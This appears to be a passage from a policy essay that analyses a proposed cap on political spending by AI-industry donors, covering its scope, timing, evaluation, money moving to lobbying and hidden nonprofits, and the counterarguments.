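The legislator first has to decide whom the cap covers. If it names only companies that develop AI, it will miss Andreessen and Horowitz, who are investors. If it covers anyone with a large stake in AI, officials will have to decide whether that includes a property company that owns data centres. A cap on every donor in every industry would avoid this problem, but it would also cover cryptocurrency donors, so she could no longer use them as a comparison.

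She could restrict several channels together by also capping gifts that nonprofits use for election advertisements. Capping lobbying would be a bad idea because it would stop companies from telling legislators about real flaws in a bill. She would do better to have companies publish which officials they met and what they asked for.

Reducing the companies' resources would do little to limit their political influence. Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and an $80 million campaign is about 0.008% of that. A company that lost half its value to a tax or a break-up could still easily afford the same campaign.

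She still has to decide which rule should take effect first. If nonprofits had to name their large donors from January 2027 and the cap started after the November 2028 election, she would have records from a full election cycle to use as a baseline. The delay would allow unlimited gifts for one more election, and donors could use the time to fill their super PACs before the deadline, as Lithuanian companies did with parties. The law could prevent that by making super PACs return any large gift they hadn't spent when the cap took effect. Given how little the AI money achieved in 2026, the delay seems worth it.

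### Naming success and failure in advance

The first election under the cap would be in 2030. Like 2026, it has no presidential race, so the two are easier to compare. She could set the review for 1 December 2031, when most nonprofits should have filed their tax returns for 2030.

She might say the cap succeeded in reducing spending if AI donors spend at least $40 million less on politics, across all channels, than the comparison predicts. But she wants to reduce influence, so she also needs to measure what companies get from Congress. Researchers could list the changes to AI bills that companies ask for and their opponents resist, and count how many Congress makes. A drop from 12 of 40 such changes before the cap to 8 of 40 afterwards could easily be chance. Including changes made in committee would give a larger sample.

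*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a way to measure AI's influence on culture. If any part of an index falls by more than a set amount within a year, a review starts automatically and the companies have to justify themselves. The legislator could similarly have a review start early if AI donors' gifts to nonprofits rose by more than $20 million in a year, so that nobody would have to win a political fight to get one.

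### Working out the result

The calculation rests on four assumptions.

- **Assumption A:** Without the cap, AI donors would spend $80 million on the 2030 congressional elections, about as much as AI super PACs spent in 2026.
- **Assumption B:** The cap stops all of it.
- **Assumption C:** Between 10% and 90% of the money moves to other channels. The low figure is in line with the working paper that found almost no change in lobbying when corporate campaign spending became legal. The high one is close to the hydraulic theory. Half is roughly what 527 groups may have replaced after the soft-money ban.
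- **Assumption D:** A dollar that moves buys half as much influence as a super PAC dollar, the same amount, or three times as much.

The table shows how much influence the donors would have left, as a share of what the $80 million would have bought.

| Money that moves | Half as effective | Equally effective | Three times as effective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $8 million (10%) | 5% | 10% | 30% |
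| $40 million (50%) | 25% | 50% | 150% |
| $72 million (90%) | 45% | 90% | 270% |

The cap reduces influence in seven of the nine cases. In the other two, donors end up with more influence than before, which, as with the property developer, could happen only if they had been spending their money badly. Given the 2026 results, it's quite possible that some donors were doing this and would benefit from the cap. The 270% figure is still too high because it leaves out diminishing returns.

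Now suppose $40 million moves to registered lobbying. At the rate of the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the companies and associations that Issue One counted spend about $160 million on lobbying over two years. Four years later, that would be about $194 million if lobbying grew by 5% a year, and $234 million if it grew by 10%. These projections differ by $40 million, the same amount that moved, so an evaluator whose growth estimate was off by five percentage points could miss all of the displacement or see it where there was none. The comparison with another industry therefore matters most in this case.

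The verdict changes more if the money moves to channels the evaluator can't see. Suppose the legislator skips the disclosure rule, and $10 million moves to lobbying and $30 million to nonprofits that don't name their donors. The evaluator sees only the lobbying and reports a displacement rate of 12.5% in money, when the true rate is 50%.

Hidden money may also do more harm per dollar. Andrews could turn the industry's support for her opponent into a nickname because voters could find out about it. If a hidden dollar were three times as harmful as an open one, and a lobbying dollar as harmful as a super PAC dollar, the $40 million would do as much harm as $100 million of super PAC spending. The cap would then have increased the total harm by a quarter while appearing to succeed. On the same assumption, about $27 million in hidden gifts would cancel the cap's whole benefit, and Anthropic's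 gift to Public First Action was already $20 million.

The threefold figure is a guess, and nobody has measured it. But the cap with disclosure is still safer, because the evaluator would see the $30 million and opponents could respond. The cap alone relies on donors not using the nonprofits they already have.

### The case against the cap

AI companies know things that legislators need to know. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count that POGO cites, but few members have ever trained a model. A company can explain that a proposed safety test would miss the most dangerous failures, or that nobody could meet a deadline. This is a good argument for leaving lobbying open, but a much weaker one for allowing super PACs, because television advertisements don't give legislators this technical information.

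The free-speech objection is harder to answer. Someone who believes that AI could kill millions of people, or cure cancer, has a good reason to spend heavily on telling voters so. The cap would stop her because of the industry she works in. According to an article published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, employees of OpenAI, Google and other companies have given money to Public First Action, which supports rules their employers might dislike. A cap on all donors would at least treat these people like everyone else.

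The companies also disagree with one another, so their spending may partly cancel out. In one Florida House race, Leading the Future's network spent about $260,000 supporting the Democrat, and Public First's network spent about $857,000 supporting the Republican. A cap that cut equal amounts from both sides might therefore have no net effect.

The two sides' spending may not be equal, however. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted just over $29 million from pro-industry groups by late October. The $79 million total therefore suggests that groups wanting stronger safeguards spent more than half of the money, although the two counts may use different methods. If the true split were $30 million to $50 million, the cap would take away a $20 million advantage from the side that wants stricter rules, making those rules less likely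 even if the legislator who proposed the cap wanted them.

Rivals also offset each other only on issues where they disagree. According to the article from Lieu's office, both networks support some safeguards, and they don't fully disagree even about whether federal law should override state law. The legislator should therefore check issue by issue whether the networks are opposed. If Congress considered a heavy tax on AI revenue, OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers could easily end up on the same side, and the tax's supporters would have far less than $80 million to spend.
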